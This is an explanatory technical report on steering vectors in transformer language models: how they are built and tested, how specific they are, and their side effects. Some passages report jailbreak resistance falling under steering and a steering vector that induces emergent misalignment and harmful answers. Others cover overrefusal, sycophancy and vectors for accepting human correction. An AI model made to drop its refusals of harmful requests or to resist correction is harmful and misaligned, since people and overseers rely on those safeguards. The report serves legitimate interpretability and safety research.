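# How specific steering vectors are, and how redundant pathways in transformers limit them

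## Directions in activation space and how they are tested

A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a language model's internal state while it runs, to change what the model writes. This requires no retraining, so the model's weights (the numbers set by training) stay the same. A related tool, the probe, uses a list of numbers to read a property of the text from the model's internal state. Both methods are based on the idea that a property such as politeness or truthfulness corresponds to a direction in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. How precisely a steering vector can act depends a good deal on the model's architecture.

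### The residual stream and the routes through it

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. This report covers transformers, a type of neural network that starts by looking up a vector for each token. Each layer then computes something from that vector and adds the result back to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. It describes the stream as a communication channel, because the stream does no processing of its own and all layers pass information to one another through it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. A layer's activation space is the space of all values the stream can take at that layer, at one token position.

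Each layer has two blocks. The attention block consists of heads that work in parallel. A head weights the current and earlier token positions, then copies a weighted mix of information from their streams to the current one, usually through a small subspace of 64 or 128 dimensions. The second block, the MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward network), works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by another matrix to return to the stream's width. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) gives the update for a modern layer in two lines:

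x_mid = x + Attention(Norm(x))

x_next = x_mid + MLP(Norm(x_mid))

Norm is a rescaling step that, in Llama 2 and similar models, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). After the last layer, the model normalises the stream once more, and the unembedding matrix converts it into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities.

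Blocks add to the stream rather than overwriting it, so a signal can pass through a block or go around it. Ferrando and colleagues show that in a simplified model with two attention layers of one head each, the input reaches the output by four routes: straight down the stream, through the first head alone, through the second alone, or through both in turn. Each further block doubles the count, so a vector added with ten blocks remaining has 1,024 routes to the output. The output is an exact sum over these routes only when attention weights and normalisation are fixed, and non-linear MLPs break the sum, but the routes still exist. Many of them may contribute very little. In a small two-layer model, Elhage and colleagues found that the paths through two successive heads hardly mattered for performance, though they speculated that such paths would matter more in larger models.

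Attention heads can also push the output in opposite directions. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) measures what each head contributes to the output of a small model that predicts the next vector in a sequence. Heads in the first layer push the output towards the right answer, while heads in the third push it away, perhaps to correct an overshoot. Later components can also compensate when an earlier one fails, which researchers call self-repair. A model can therefore have many pathways that bypass an intervention at one site.

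### Reading and adding a direction

A direction is a vector whose length we ignore, so we can represent it by a unit vector u, which has length one. The dot product h·u is then how far an activation h extends in that direction.

Take a model whose stream has three dimensions. Two formal letters produce the activations (4, 5, 1) and (6, 5, 3) at some layer, and two casual messages produce (1, 2, 3) and (3, 0, 1). The standard recipe for a steering vector is a difference of averages:

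v = mean(h on positive prompts) − mean(h on negative prompts)

Here v = (5, 5, 2) − (2, 1, 2) = (3, 4, 0). Its length is 5, so the unit vector is u = (0.6, 0.8, 0).

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activation's entries, adds a constant, and classifies the activation by the sign of the result. Researchers normally fit the weights to labelled examples, but this toy example uses u as the weights. The formal letters average 7 along u and the casual messages average 2, so the probe can be h·u − 4.5, with positive scores meaning "formal". A new message with activation h = (1, 2, 2) scores 2.2 − 4.5 = −2.3, so the probe classifies it as casual.

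Steering uses the same vector to write:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength. With α = 1, the new activation is (4, 6, 2) and the probe's score rises to 2.7. The probe now classifies the activation as "formal", but the model may not write formally, because the later layers may respond to something other than what the probe measures. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that probes detect correlations, not causal variables.

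Because of normalisation, a large push along one direction shrinks everything else the next block receives, including properties that nobody meant to change. Steering leaves the third entry of h at 2, but the next block receives h divided by its root mean square. In that rescaled copy, the entry is about 1.15 before steering and about 0.46 after it.

### Where activation steering came from

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, introduced the simplest version, activation addition. They run a model on a pair of prompts such as "Love" and "Hate", subtract one set of activations from the other at a chosen layer, and add a multiple of the difference while the model processes a new prompt. This replaces the optimisation that earlier researchers had run separately for each steering vector. In GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters,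 a vector for weddings raised the share of completions with wedding-related words from about 2% to over 90% at the best layer. At a fixed strength, most vectors for other topics raised the share of relevant completions by only 5 to 20 percentage points, and the one for "art" failed.

A vector computed from a single pair of prompts is noisy because the prompts differ in more than the property of interest. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) introduced contrastive activation addition, which averages over hundreds of pairs. Both prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question and differ only in the final answer letter, one matching the target behaviour and the other its opposite. The resulting vector is added at every token position after the user's prompt. On 50 held-out questions, Llama 2 13B Chat gave the answers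 that accept correction or modification by humans an average probability of 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with the vector added and 0.45 with it subtracted. For sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), subtracting the vector lowered the average probability from 0.63 to 0.56, but adding it also lowered the probability, to 0.60. Larger multipliers also degraded the quality of free-form text, so the experimenters kept them small.

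None of these numbers measures how much the effect depends on the vector's particular direction rather than on adding any vector at all. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses the same method, with random vectors of equal length as a control. If a random vector changed the answers as much as the steering vector did, that would weaken the claim that the steering vector encodes the behaviour. Having a larger effect than random vectors is one of several things people mean when they call a steering vector specific.

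### Removing a direction and patching an activation

Steering asks what happens when there is more of something. Ablation asks what happens without it. In its crude form a researcher replaces a component's whole output with zeros, or with its average over many inputs. A more selective form removes only the part of an activation that lies along one direction:

h′ = h − (h·u)u

For h = (1, 2, 2), the part along u is 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (1.32, 1.76, 0), and removing it leaves (−0.32, 0.24, 2). The dot product of this vector with u is zero, so a probe along u no longer gives any information about the message. Zero is not a neutral value here. The four example prompts had values along u between 1.8 and 7.6, so the edited activation may be one that never occurs in the model's ordinary use. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call replacement with the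 average slightly more principled, because an activation of zero has no special meaning. In the toy case the average along u is 4.5, and restoring that amount gives (2.38, 3.84, 2). Both edits apply only at the layer where they are made, and a later block can write along u again.

Activation patching replaces an activation with one the model computed on another prompt, rather than with an invented value. Heimersheim and Nanda's example uses the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". Researchers run the model on the Louvre prompt and save an activation. They then run it on the Colosseum prompt, substitute the saved activation for the original, and check how far the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". The prompts match in language and grammar, so a shift suggests that the patched part of the model handles the landmark.

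Suppose, back in three dimensions, that another formal letter produced s = (5, 4, 1). A full patch replaces (1, 2, 2) with (5, 4, 1), which also brings in whatever else distinguished the two texts. One can instead patch a single direction by replacing h's part along u with s's part. Since s·u = 6.2, the result is (3.4, 5.2, 2). *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form of this intervention, for subspaces of any size. A difference from steering that matters for fine control is that a patch sets the value along u to one that the model produced on a real input. Steering shifts the existing value, and with α = 1 it would move the most formal of the four examples from 7.6 to 12.6, well outside the range of the data.

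Patching results need careful interpretation. On the usual reading, given in *PatchLens* (2026), if patching moves the output towards the source prompt's answer, the activation was sufficient to produce that answer in the new context. A null result needs particular care because it doesn't establish that the relevant information was somewhere else, although the usual reading treats it as evidence of that. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a circuit in which a result requires two components together, so patching the right value into either one alone changes nothing. They also describe the reverse case, in which either component suffices, so corrupting one changes nothing because the other still supplies the answer.

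### The linear representation hypothesis

The common justification for this vector arithmetic is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. If the hypothesis holds for a given feature, we can measure the feature by taking the dot product of the activations with its direction, and change it by adding a multiple of that direction to the activations.

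Researchers contest the linear representation hypothesis, partly because they mean different things by it. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats it as a family of hypotheses. The strong version, that all features are linear directions, has well-documented counterexamples. Lee and colleagues list studies finding that days of the week lie on a circle and that the numbers in two-digit addition lie on a spiral. The weak version, that some features are linear, has strong support but is nearly impossible to refute, since a defender can always reply that a feature that fails the test is not one of the linear ones. Lee and colleagues want researchers to specify the model, layer, feature and data for every claim.

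Whether a probe finds a feature can depend on how the feature is defined. Probes on a model trained on the board game Othello identified black and white pieces with only 62–75% accuracy. When the experimenters relabelled the same pieces as "mine" and "yours", accuracy at the fourth layer rose to 99%. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a feature has no direction, because the model may encode the same information linearly under a different description.

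A successful probe is evidence that a feature forms a linear pattern. Lee and colleagues separate this claim from the claim that later computation uses the pattern, which only an intervention can test. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) similarly distinguishes features that a model represents linearly from those it can also access linearly. The main theoretical results cover only the last layer, whereas probes and steering tend to work best in the middle of the network, and nobody has a settled explanation for this gap.

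A straight line may be a poor approximation to whatever the model computes, which is a practical concern for steering. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 behaviours and found that steering was less reliable where the individual differences between positive and negative examples pointed in different directions, so that their average did not represent anything specific.

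The early successes were mostly on broad targets. Turner and colleagues present their method as a way to control high-level properties, and their examples are topic and sentiment, which affect a whole passage and which a model can express through many word choices. A vector can also make a model formal or make it write code. Someone who adds 47 and 38 on paper carries a 1 from the units to the tens, and a model may hold some equivalent of that 1 at a particular layer and position. A stricter test of steering is whether a vector can change the carried 1 and nothing else.

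## What it means for a steering vector to be specific

A steering vector that changed only a carried 1 in an addition problem would be specific in every sense. Researchers usually mean something weaker when they call a vector specific. Some mean that a random vector would not have had the same effect, and others mean that the vector has no side effects. A vector can meet one of these standards and fail the other, so each claim needs its own control experiment.

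### Efficacy and three kinds of specificity

Efficacy is how much a vector changes the behaviour it targets. If a model writes formally in 20% of its answers without a formality vector and in 70% with it, the vector's efficacy is 50 percentage points.

Directional specificity means that the effect depends on the steering vector's direction, so other vectors of the same length do not produce it. The control is to add random vectors of that length. If these raised the share of formal answers from 20% to 35% on average, then 15 points of the steering vector's 50-point increase would come from adding almost any vector of that length, and 35 from the choice of direction.

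Behavioural specificity means that the vector changes the target behaviour and leaves other behaviours alone. The control is to measure those other behaviours, both related and unrelated. Suppose the formality vector also raises the share of answers that hedge from 20% to 60%. Its efficacy is still 50 points, but formality has gained only 10 points more than hedging. An evaluator who measured both might conclude that the vector produces cautious official prose rather than formality alone. The 10-point gap is not enough by itself to measure specificity, because a vector that raised formality by 10 points and hedging by none would have the same gap and be far more precise. Measuring unrelated behaviours, such as accuracy in arithmetic, shows whether the vector has damaged the model in general.

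A steering vector is computationally specific if it changes a value that later steps use according to that value's meaning. Researchers can test this by checking the vector's downstream effects. For example, 42 + 36 = 78 involves no carry. A vector that set the carry to 1 should change the answer to 88, but so would a vector that only made the model more likely to write 8 as the first digit. Testing both on 52 + 36, which equals 88, would distinguish them, because a false carry would change the answer to 98 and a preference for 8 would leave it unchanged. Comparisons with random vectors and tests on unrelated behaviours would not reveal this difference. Benchmarks of steering side effects score what the model writes and do not include tests like the one with 52 + 36, although researchers have designed related controls for function vectors, which make a model carry out a task such as translating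 a word.

Reliability, which is how consistently a vector works from one input to the next, is separate from all of these. A vector that made every answer both formal and evasive would be perfectly reliable but not specific. An average gain of 50 points could mean that 50 prompts in 100 switched from casual to formal and none switched back, or that 60 switched to formal while 10 of the 20 that were already formal became casual.

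### Reliability across inputs

Early work on steering mostly reported averages. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) looked at individual questions. They applied contrastive activation addition to 40 multiple-choice datasets in two models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. For each question, they subtracted the logit of the opposite answer from the logit of the answer that matched the target behaviour. They did this at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line, whose slope they call steerability. A negative slope means that the vector pushes the model away from the target behaviour. In several datasets, almost half the questions had negative slopes.

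Part of the variation came from the letters that labelled the answers. Tan and colleagues had randomised whether A or B marked the target answer, so the average difference should not have favoured either letter. Steering still worked better when the target answer had one particular letter, and that letter changed with the dataset. It was B in a dataset on accepting correction and A in one on whether the model knows it is a language model. Balancing the letters across examples therefore does not guarantee that a vector works equally well for both.

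The vectors usually kept working when the experimenters added new instructions to the prompt, though less well on average. They transferred best between prompts on which the unsteered model already behaved similarly. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use steering to produce behaviour the model does not normally show.

Braun and colleagues found the same unreliability in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of the test questions, ranging from 3% to 50% across their 36 datasets. They also built vectors from the same questions using seven types of prompt that differed in whether they included the answer, an instruction or worked examples. All seven worked about equally well on average, but the vectors for the same behaviour often pointed in quite different directions. Their cosine similarities (the dot product of two unit vectors, which is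 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones) ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Sampling noise cannot explain this spread, because redrawing 200 or more training examples for the same prompt type gave vectors with similarities above 0.99.

Steering was more reliable where the activations for positive and negative examples formed separate clusters along the vector than where the clusters overlapped. All of this evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, and Braun and colleagues used only one model, so the exact proportions may not carry over to long answers or newer models.

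### What random directions can show

The standard control for directional specificity, a random vector of the same length, has two weaknesses. First, vectors of equal length can disturb a model by different amounts, because it may be very sensitive to some directions and barely respond to others. Second, random directions are almost perpendicular to the steering vector, so the control doesn't show whether more similar directions would work as well. In a space of d dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and a fixed one has a standard deviation of about 1/√d, or roughly 0.014 when d is 5,000.

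Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, tried to correct both problems. They replaced length with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another, and applied it to the model's next-token probabilities with and without steering. For a small push of strength c along a direction v, the divergence is approximately

KL ≈ ½ c² vᵀFv

where the matrix F, called the Fisher information, describes how sensitive the output probabilities are to changes in each direction. The experimenters chose c separately for each vector, so that every vector disturbed the model about equally on neutral prompts.

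They then compared an anti-sycophancy vector in Qwen3-14B with 960 other directions. The steering vector raised the score, a difference between the logits of two answers, by 4.23. The 320 fully random directions raised it by 1.12 on average, or 26.5% as much. None of them matched the steering vector, and reversing the vector's sign changed the score by −3.90, so the direction clearly matters.

However, vectors only partly aligned with the steering vector also produced most of its effect. Those with a cosine similarity to it of about 0.3 produced 73% of the effect, and those at about 0.5 produced 85%. The result supports a claim about a wide region of activation space and gives little reason to think that the steering vector itself is special. Luo and colleagues made this comparison after seeing their main results, and tested only one behaviour at one layer of one model. The effect of other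 steering vectors may fall off faster as alignment decreases.

They also tried a stricter control, which rebuilds the vector from the same prompt pairs but decides by coin flip which prompt in each pair counts as positive. This should make the labels meaningless while leaving the rest of the method unchanged. Four of 320 such vectors beat the real one, so it failed the 1% threshold they had set in advance. But all four had cosines above 0.8 with the steering vector, and a quarter of all the coin-flip vectors had cosines above 0.5. The differences between the prompts in each pair already lay largely along one line, so adding them with random signs often gave a vector along the same line. The failure is therefore weak evidence about how the steering vector would compare with directions unrelated to it. The tests are strict but can be passed, since a vector for continuing English text in French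 passed all of them in Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

A vector that outperforms other directions may still produce a different behaviour from the intended one. An anti-sycophancy vector should make a model correct users who are wrong and agree with users who are right. Luo and colleagues tested this in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-14B with two prompts for each of 64 facts, one from a mistaken user and one from a correct user. On both automatic scores, steering improved both models' responses to mistaken users. In three of the four combinations of model and score, it also worsened responses to correct users, as one would expect if the vector made models contradict people whether or not they were right. In human ratings of free-form answers, steering made DeepSeek-V2-Lite give mistaken users the correct fact 17 percentage points more often, without making its answers to correct users worse.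 For Qwen3-14B, the gain with mistaken users was under 2 points and could have been zero.

### Effects on other behaviours

Most papers on steering methods check no more than whether the steered model still writes fluently or keeps its scores on standard benchmarks. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, call this general specificity and add two harder requirements. Control specificity means that the vector preserves behaviours closely related to the target behaviour. Robust specificity means that it still preserves them when the inputs change, for instance when someone tries to trick the model.

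Their main experiment concerned overrefusal, where a model rejects a harmless request, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play, because it resembles a harmful one. They wanted to reduce these refusals while the model continued to refuse harmful requests. They tested five steering methods on four models with between 2 and 8 billion parameters, and included examples of proper refusal in the training data. In Llama-3.1-8B, a difference-of-averages vector raised compliance with the harmless requests from 84% to 92%, while the model's safety score on plainly harmful requests fell slightly, from 0.97 to 0.93. When they put jailbreaks, texts written to get around a model's safeguards, in front of harmful requests, the vector lowered the score from 0.55 to 0.27.

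Resistance to jailbreaks fell in all 20 combinations of method and model, by 0.05 to 0.30. To find the cause, Goyal and Daumé examined the activations of Qwen-2.5-7B. Harmful requests with a jailbreak attached lay close to harmless requests, so steering that increased compliance with one kind probably increased compliance with the other. In a second experiment, vectors that made models rely on supplied text when it contradicted their own knowledge also made them rely on irrelevant text. In their example, a steered model is asked who won a basketball championship in 1994 and names the 1996 winner because the prompt mentions that team. A vector can look behaviourally specific on one set of inputs and not on another, so a claim of specificity should state which inputs it covers.

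Other researchers have measured many behaviours at once. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, a benchmark first released as *SteeringControl*, steered three models to reduce bias, reduce hallucination or increase harmfulness. They tested the effects on 17 datasets covering seven areas of safety. They summarise side effects as the root mean square of the changes on all datasets outside the target area, and call this entanglement:

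entanglement = √(average of (score with steering − score without)²)

Squaring prevents gains on one dataset from cancelling losses on another, but the average can still hide a large loss on a single dataset. If a vector lowered one score by 20 points and left 15 others unchanged, the entanglement would be only 5 points.

Moral and political judgements changed most, along with social behaviours such as flattering users or encouraging them to keep chatting. Reasoning scores hardly moved, with entanglement below 2% throughout, so a benchmark of reasoning alone would have missed most of the side effects. The effects also differed by model. Vectors meant to reduce hallucination moved Gemma-2-2B's political answers to the left and Llama-3.1-8B's to the right.

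In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how steering one behaviour changes others. They defined 67 behaviours, such as thoroughness, concision and refusal, and tried to build a steering vector for each in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. In each model, between 47 and 52 of the vectors reliably changed their target behaviour. For each vector, they found the range of strengths that kept the text coherent, then generated answers to 96 prompts at five strengths within that range. Another language model scored every answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours. The slope of each score against steering strength gives one entry in a table with steered behaviours as rows and measured behaviours as columns.

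Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects per vector. The median side effect moved the score by 0.20 to 0.25 points across the full range of strengths. Random directions moved scores by only about 0.007, much less than the random vectors Luo and colleagues tested. Luo and colleagues scaled each random vector until it disturbed the model's predictions as much as the steering vector did. This probably made their random vectors longer and may explain part of the difference.

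The side effects were asymmetric. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. Researchers sometimes use the cosine between two steering vectors to predict whether one will interfere with the other, but the cosine is the same in either order, so it cannot correctly predict both effects in such a pair. The best similarity measure explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. A vector's cosine with the refusal direction, which people use as a safety check, had no positive correlation with the vector's measured effect on refusal.

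Ong and colleagues did better by using ordinary unsteered text to estimate how a change at the steered layer would look a few layers later, then applying probes to the result. For the side effects it ranked as largest, this method correctly predicted whether the behaviour would increase or decrease in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. The scores deserve some caution because blind human ratings reproduced the language-model judge's ordering on only four of the 15 behaviours checked, although a second language model agreed closely with the judge.

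These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how much harm another method would do for the same benefit. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, including ordinary prompting and fine-tuning, on two Gemma-2 models. The task was to work a given concept into answers to unrelated instructions. The paper averaged eleven measures of side effects and plotted the average against how strongly the answers expressed the concept. No activation method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without also causing greater side effects. The table shows results for three methods on Gemma-2-2B with English prompts, with every score on a scale from 0 to 2. A-PSR is a trained method that adjusts its strength at each token, and DiffMean is the plain difference of averages.

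| Method | Gain in concept expression | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| DiffMean | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

This task makes some loss of relevance unavoidable, because an answer about cooking that must mention bridges will wander off topic. Prompted answers had to meet the same requirement, but they lost much less relevance. A-PSR reached a higher level of expression than prompting did, so steering may still be worthwhile for someone who needs a very strong effect and can tolerate the damage. The ranking also weights all eleven side effects equally, which may not suit a user who cares mainly about one of them.

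A vector can also have broad effects when its source looks narrow. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning (further training) on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether a vector could transfer this effect to a model without retraining it. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code, ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same 6,000 coding prompts, and used the average difference in activations as the vector. They then added the vector to the original model and gave it harmful requests unrelated to code. On one benchmark, the original model gave coherent harmful answers to none of the requests, the fine-tuned model to 19.8% and the steered model to 23.3%.

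The experiment shows that narrow training data do not guarantee a narrow direction. The fine-tuned model was already unsafe in many areas, and the vector captures the difference between that model and the original, so this is not evidence that a narrow vector's effects spread by themselves. Both benchmarks in the main experiment consist of harmful requests, so the results mostly measure a loss of refusal. Earlier work on emergent misalignment treated loss of refusal as a separate problem, since a misaligned model may still refuse direct requests for harm.

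### Bad vector, entangled behaviour or excessive dose

A side effect of steering can come from the vector, the behaviour or the steering strength. A bad vector contains something that the target behaviour doesn't need. If the behaviour is entangled with the side effect in that model, any method of producing the behaviour will also produce the side effect. Steering too strongly makes other processing in the model break down, even if the vector's direction is good.

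The simplest test for an excessive dose is to reduce the steering strength. At low strengths, every effect grows roughly in proportion to the strength, so halving the strength of the formality vector should cut the 50-point gain in formality to about 25 and the 40-point gain in hedging to about 20. If the hedging gain fell to 5 points instead, most of the side effect at full strength would have come from the excessive dose. Ong and colleagues found only minor departures from linearity within their coherent range, so an excessive dose probably doesn't explain most of the side effects they measured. Yang and colleagues found that weak steering sometimes improved scores it wasn't meant to affect, and that reversing the vector removed or reversed those improvements, which would not happen if the cause were general damage.

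Testing a steering vector at too few strengths can also hide a side effect. When Cao and colleagues varied the strength of their vector, the share of coherent harmful answers was 0.32% at strength 1, 37.38% at 2.5, 12.78% at 3 and 0% at 5. At strength 5, only 4 of the model's 313 answers were coherent enough to count, so the 0% doesn't mean the model had become safe. Testing only the lowest and highest strengths would have missed the problem. The percentages also depend on details of the set-up, since the main experiment gave 23.3% at strength 3.

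Researchers can test whether a side effect comes from the particular vector by building a second vector for the same behaviour, setting its strength to give the same efficacy, and comparing the side effects. Siu and colleagues come close to this test with two methods that both made Llama-3.1-8B invent fewer facts. One method also made the model contradict supplied text less often, while the other made it do so more often. The model could therefore invent fewer facts without contradicting the text more. For overrefusal, Goyal and Daumé's results suggest that the side effect is harder to avoid, since all five of their methods weakened the model's defences against jailbreaks. However, all five used the same kinds of examples, so a flaw in the data could have affected every one of them.

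Producing a behaviour without steering, for example with a prompt, tests whether its side effects come from the behaviour itself. If a model prompted for formal answers hedges as often as the steered model, changing the vector is unlikely to help. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, prompting expressed the concepts more strongly than DiffMean but damaged relevance and fluency much less, so most of DiffMean's damage did not come from the concepts themselves. The results of Ong and colleagues also suggest that the behaviours themselves were not the main source of side effects. A single pattern, a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers, accounted for about 64% of the variation in their table of side effects, whereas the main pattern in ordinary unsteered answers accounted for at most 10%. The opposite signs of the effects between thoroughness and disclosure of uncertainty are harder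 to interpret. If the two simply tended to occur together, increasing either should increase the other. But a thorough answer may contain more claims to be uncertain about, while an answer full of caveats may leave less room for content, so the opposite signs could still come from the behaviours themselves.

Running these tests on one vector at equal efficacy would show how much each cause contributes to its side effects. Suppose that, for the same 50-point gain in formality, the original vector raises hedging by 40 points, a second vector by 25 and a prompt by 15. If the proportions also hold at half strength, steering strength is not the main cause. At least 15 of the 40 points then come from the choice of vector, since the second vector avoids them. Another 10 separate the second vector from the prompt, and a better vector might avoid those too. The last 15 may be part of formality as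 this model has learned it, unless some other prompt can produce formal answers with less hedging.

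## Whether one direction can change one narrow computation

A narrow computation is a single step inside a model, such as carrying a 1 in addition, that produces a value later steps use. Writing formally isn't a narrow computation, because no later step depends on a single value of formality. Changing a narrow computation therefore requires a computationally specific vector.

Some narrow targets are harder than they look. A vector that changes the continent a model assigns to Paris should not change the language or the time zone, but the model may store all three together. A missing type annotation in a program (the label saying that a variable holds, say, a number or text) may have several acceptable answers, so a better answer after steering may not mean that the vector selected one type. The smallest target is a hidden bit, a value of 0 or 1 that the model keeps updating. As with the carry,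 a vector could produce the right output without changing the stored value, but researchers who know the update rule can predict what changing that value would cause.

### A hidden bit with a known update rule

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) built a task around a hidden bit. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a sequence of moves through eight states and write down the state after each move. The rules for the moves came from two mathematical groups, Q8 and D8.

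The eight states of Q8 are 1, i, j, k and their negatives. Each move multiplies the current state on the left by i, j or one of their inverses. The products depend on order, since i·j = k but j·i = −k. (The model was given arbitrary letters in place of these symbols.) The symbol without its sign is the visible part of the state, and it depends only on which moves have occurred. The sign is the hidden bit, and it also depends on the order of the moves. Starting from 1, i followed by j leads to −k, while j followed by i leads to k. D8, the group of symmetries of a square, has the same visible part but a different rule for the hidden bit.

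Suppose the model has just written k and the next move is i, so the correct next state is i·k = −j. The experimenters leave the written k in place but change the activation at that position so that it represents −k. If the model computes from the edited value, it should now get i·(−k) = j. If it doesn't use the edited value, it should still get −j.

The edit itself is

h′ = h + P(μ_new − μ_old)

where μ_old is the average activation for the current state and μ_new is the average for the state with the opposite sign. P keeps only the part of the difference that lies in a 16-dimensional subspace, so this is a rank-16 edit. The experimenters estimated the subspace and the averages on separate examples and made the edit at layer 12 of 28. It closely resembles an ordinary difference-of-averages steering vector, but it acts on one token only, and its strength is the natural difference between two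 states with no multiplier.

After the rank-16 edit, the model's next sign agreed with the edited state in 80% of cases in Q8 and 91% in D8. Edits in random 16-dimensional subspaces, or in directions perpendicular to the chosen one, gave about 2%. The baseline is 2% rather than 50% because an ineffective edit leaves the model's original answer in place, and that answer was nearly always right for the unedited state. Replacing the whole activation worked no better than the rank-16 edit.

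These results alone could also come from a vector that pushes the output towards a fixed sign. The move-swap test checks for this by changing the move while keeping the edited state the same. From −k, for example, the move i leads to j (plus sign), while the move j leads to −i (minus sign). The model's answers matched the actual move more often than the alternative move, by 57 percentage points in Q8 and 68 in D8.

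An edit might also copy an answer already computed in the runs that supplied the new activation. For the conflicting-continuation test, Shih and colleagues took the activation from a single run that had reached the desired state but whose next sign was wrong for the new move. The model followed the new move in 80% of cases in Q8 and 90% in D8, and gave the other run's next sign in the rest. Because there are only two possible signs, this wrong answer is also the one the model would have given without the edit, so the 20% in Q8 includes both copied answers and failed edits. The main Q8 test already had about 20% failures, so copying can explain little of that 20%.

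These tests don't rule out the possibility that the edit made the model invert its next answer instead of changing the stored sign. Flipping the sign before a move always flips it afterwards, because i·(−k) = −(i·k), so both kinds of edit would give the same results. Inversion seems less likely, since a simple push towards plus or minus could not invert the answer, and the experimenters also found the connection through which the model reads the edited position.

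The model could use the bit only because of its training. Shih and colleagues compared the original model, a version fine-tuned on the same moves but only on final answers, and the version that wrote out every state. A probe could read the current sign perfectly from the edited position in all three, as expected when the sign is a token in the text. But the edit changed the next state only in the third version, while agreement stayed at chance in the other two. The edit also worked in a second model, Mistral-7B, with agreement of 93% in Q8 and 94% in D8, and again passed the move-swap and conflicting-continuation tests.

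In the main tests, the experimenters supplied the correct states up to the edit. They also tested the model when it wrote its own states, keeping only the runs that were correct up to the edit. In these runs, the next sign followed the edit in 66% of cases in Q8, below the 70% success threshold they had set in advance, and in 90% in D8. The final answer followed the edited state in 72% of cases in Q8 and 85% in D8.

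### One route in Q8, several in D8

In Q8, one direction out of 3,584 was enough for the edit to reach full strength and change the bit. D8 needed two directions. The model did not use the direction along which the D8 activations varied most, and an edit along that direction alone pushed the answer the wrong way.

Shih and colleagues then tested which components carried the edited bit to the next state. They disabled 38 candidates one at a time. Most were attention edges, the connections that let one token position read from another at a given layer. They scored each result by the share of answers that followed the edited state minus the share that followed the original. In Q8, disabling one edge at layer 22 cut the score by 94%, from 0.595 to 0.035, and restoring it brought back the whole effect. Disabling a similar edge that read the visible part of the state made almost no difference,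 and no other candidate lowered the score by more than 15%.

The same edge was the strongest candidate in D8, but disabling it removed only 24% of the effect. Disabling a fixed set of four edges removed 68.7% on average over ten samples of the data. Random sets of four from the same candidates rarely removed as much, so the chosen edges seem to form a real but incomplete route.

The edges in that set did not contribute independently. On the eight samples not used to choose the set, the layer-23 edge alone lowered the score by only 0.069, the least of the four. But leaving it out of the set reduced the set's effect by 0.258, the second-largest reduction. This pattern would be expected if the edges partly compensate for one another. A researcher who tested edges one at a time would have dismissed the layer-23 edge. The value takes up only one or two dimensions in both groups, so its compactness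 gives little indication of how many routes use it.

### Function vectors and natural scale

Most steering vectors have no update rule to test them against. Function vectors are a useful intermediate case because they make a model carry out a definite task. If a prompt pairs *dog* with *perro* and *cat* with *gato* and then gives a new English word, a language model will usually continue with its Spanish translation. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), Todd and colleagues found a small set of attention heads that carry information about which task the examples show. They averaged each head's output over many prompts for one task and summed the averages. Adding the resulting vector to the model's activations can make it perform the task without working examples. According to *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), Hendel and colleagues discovered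 such vectors at about the same time.

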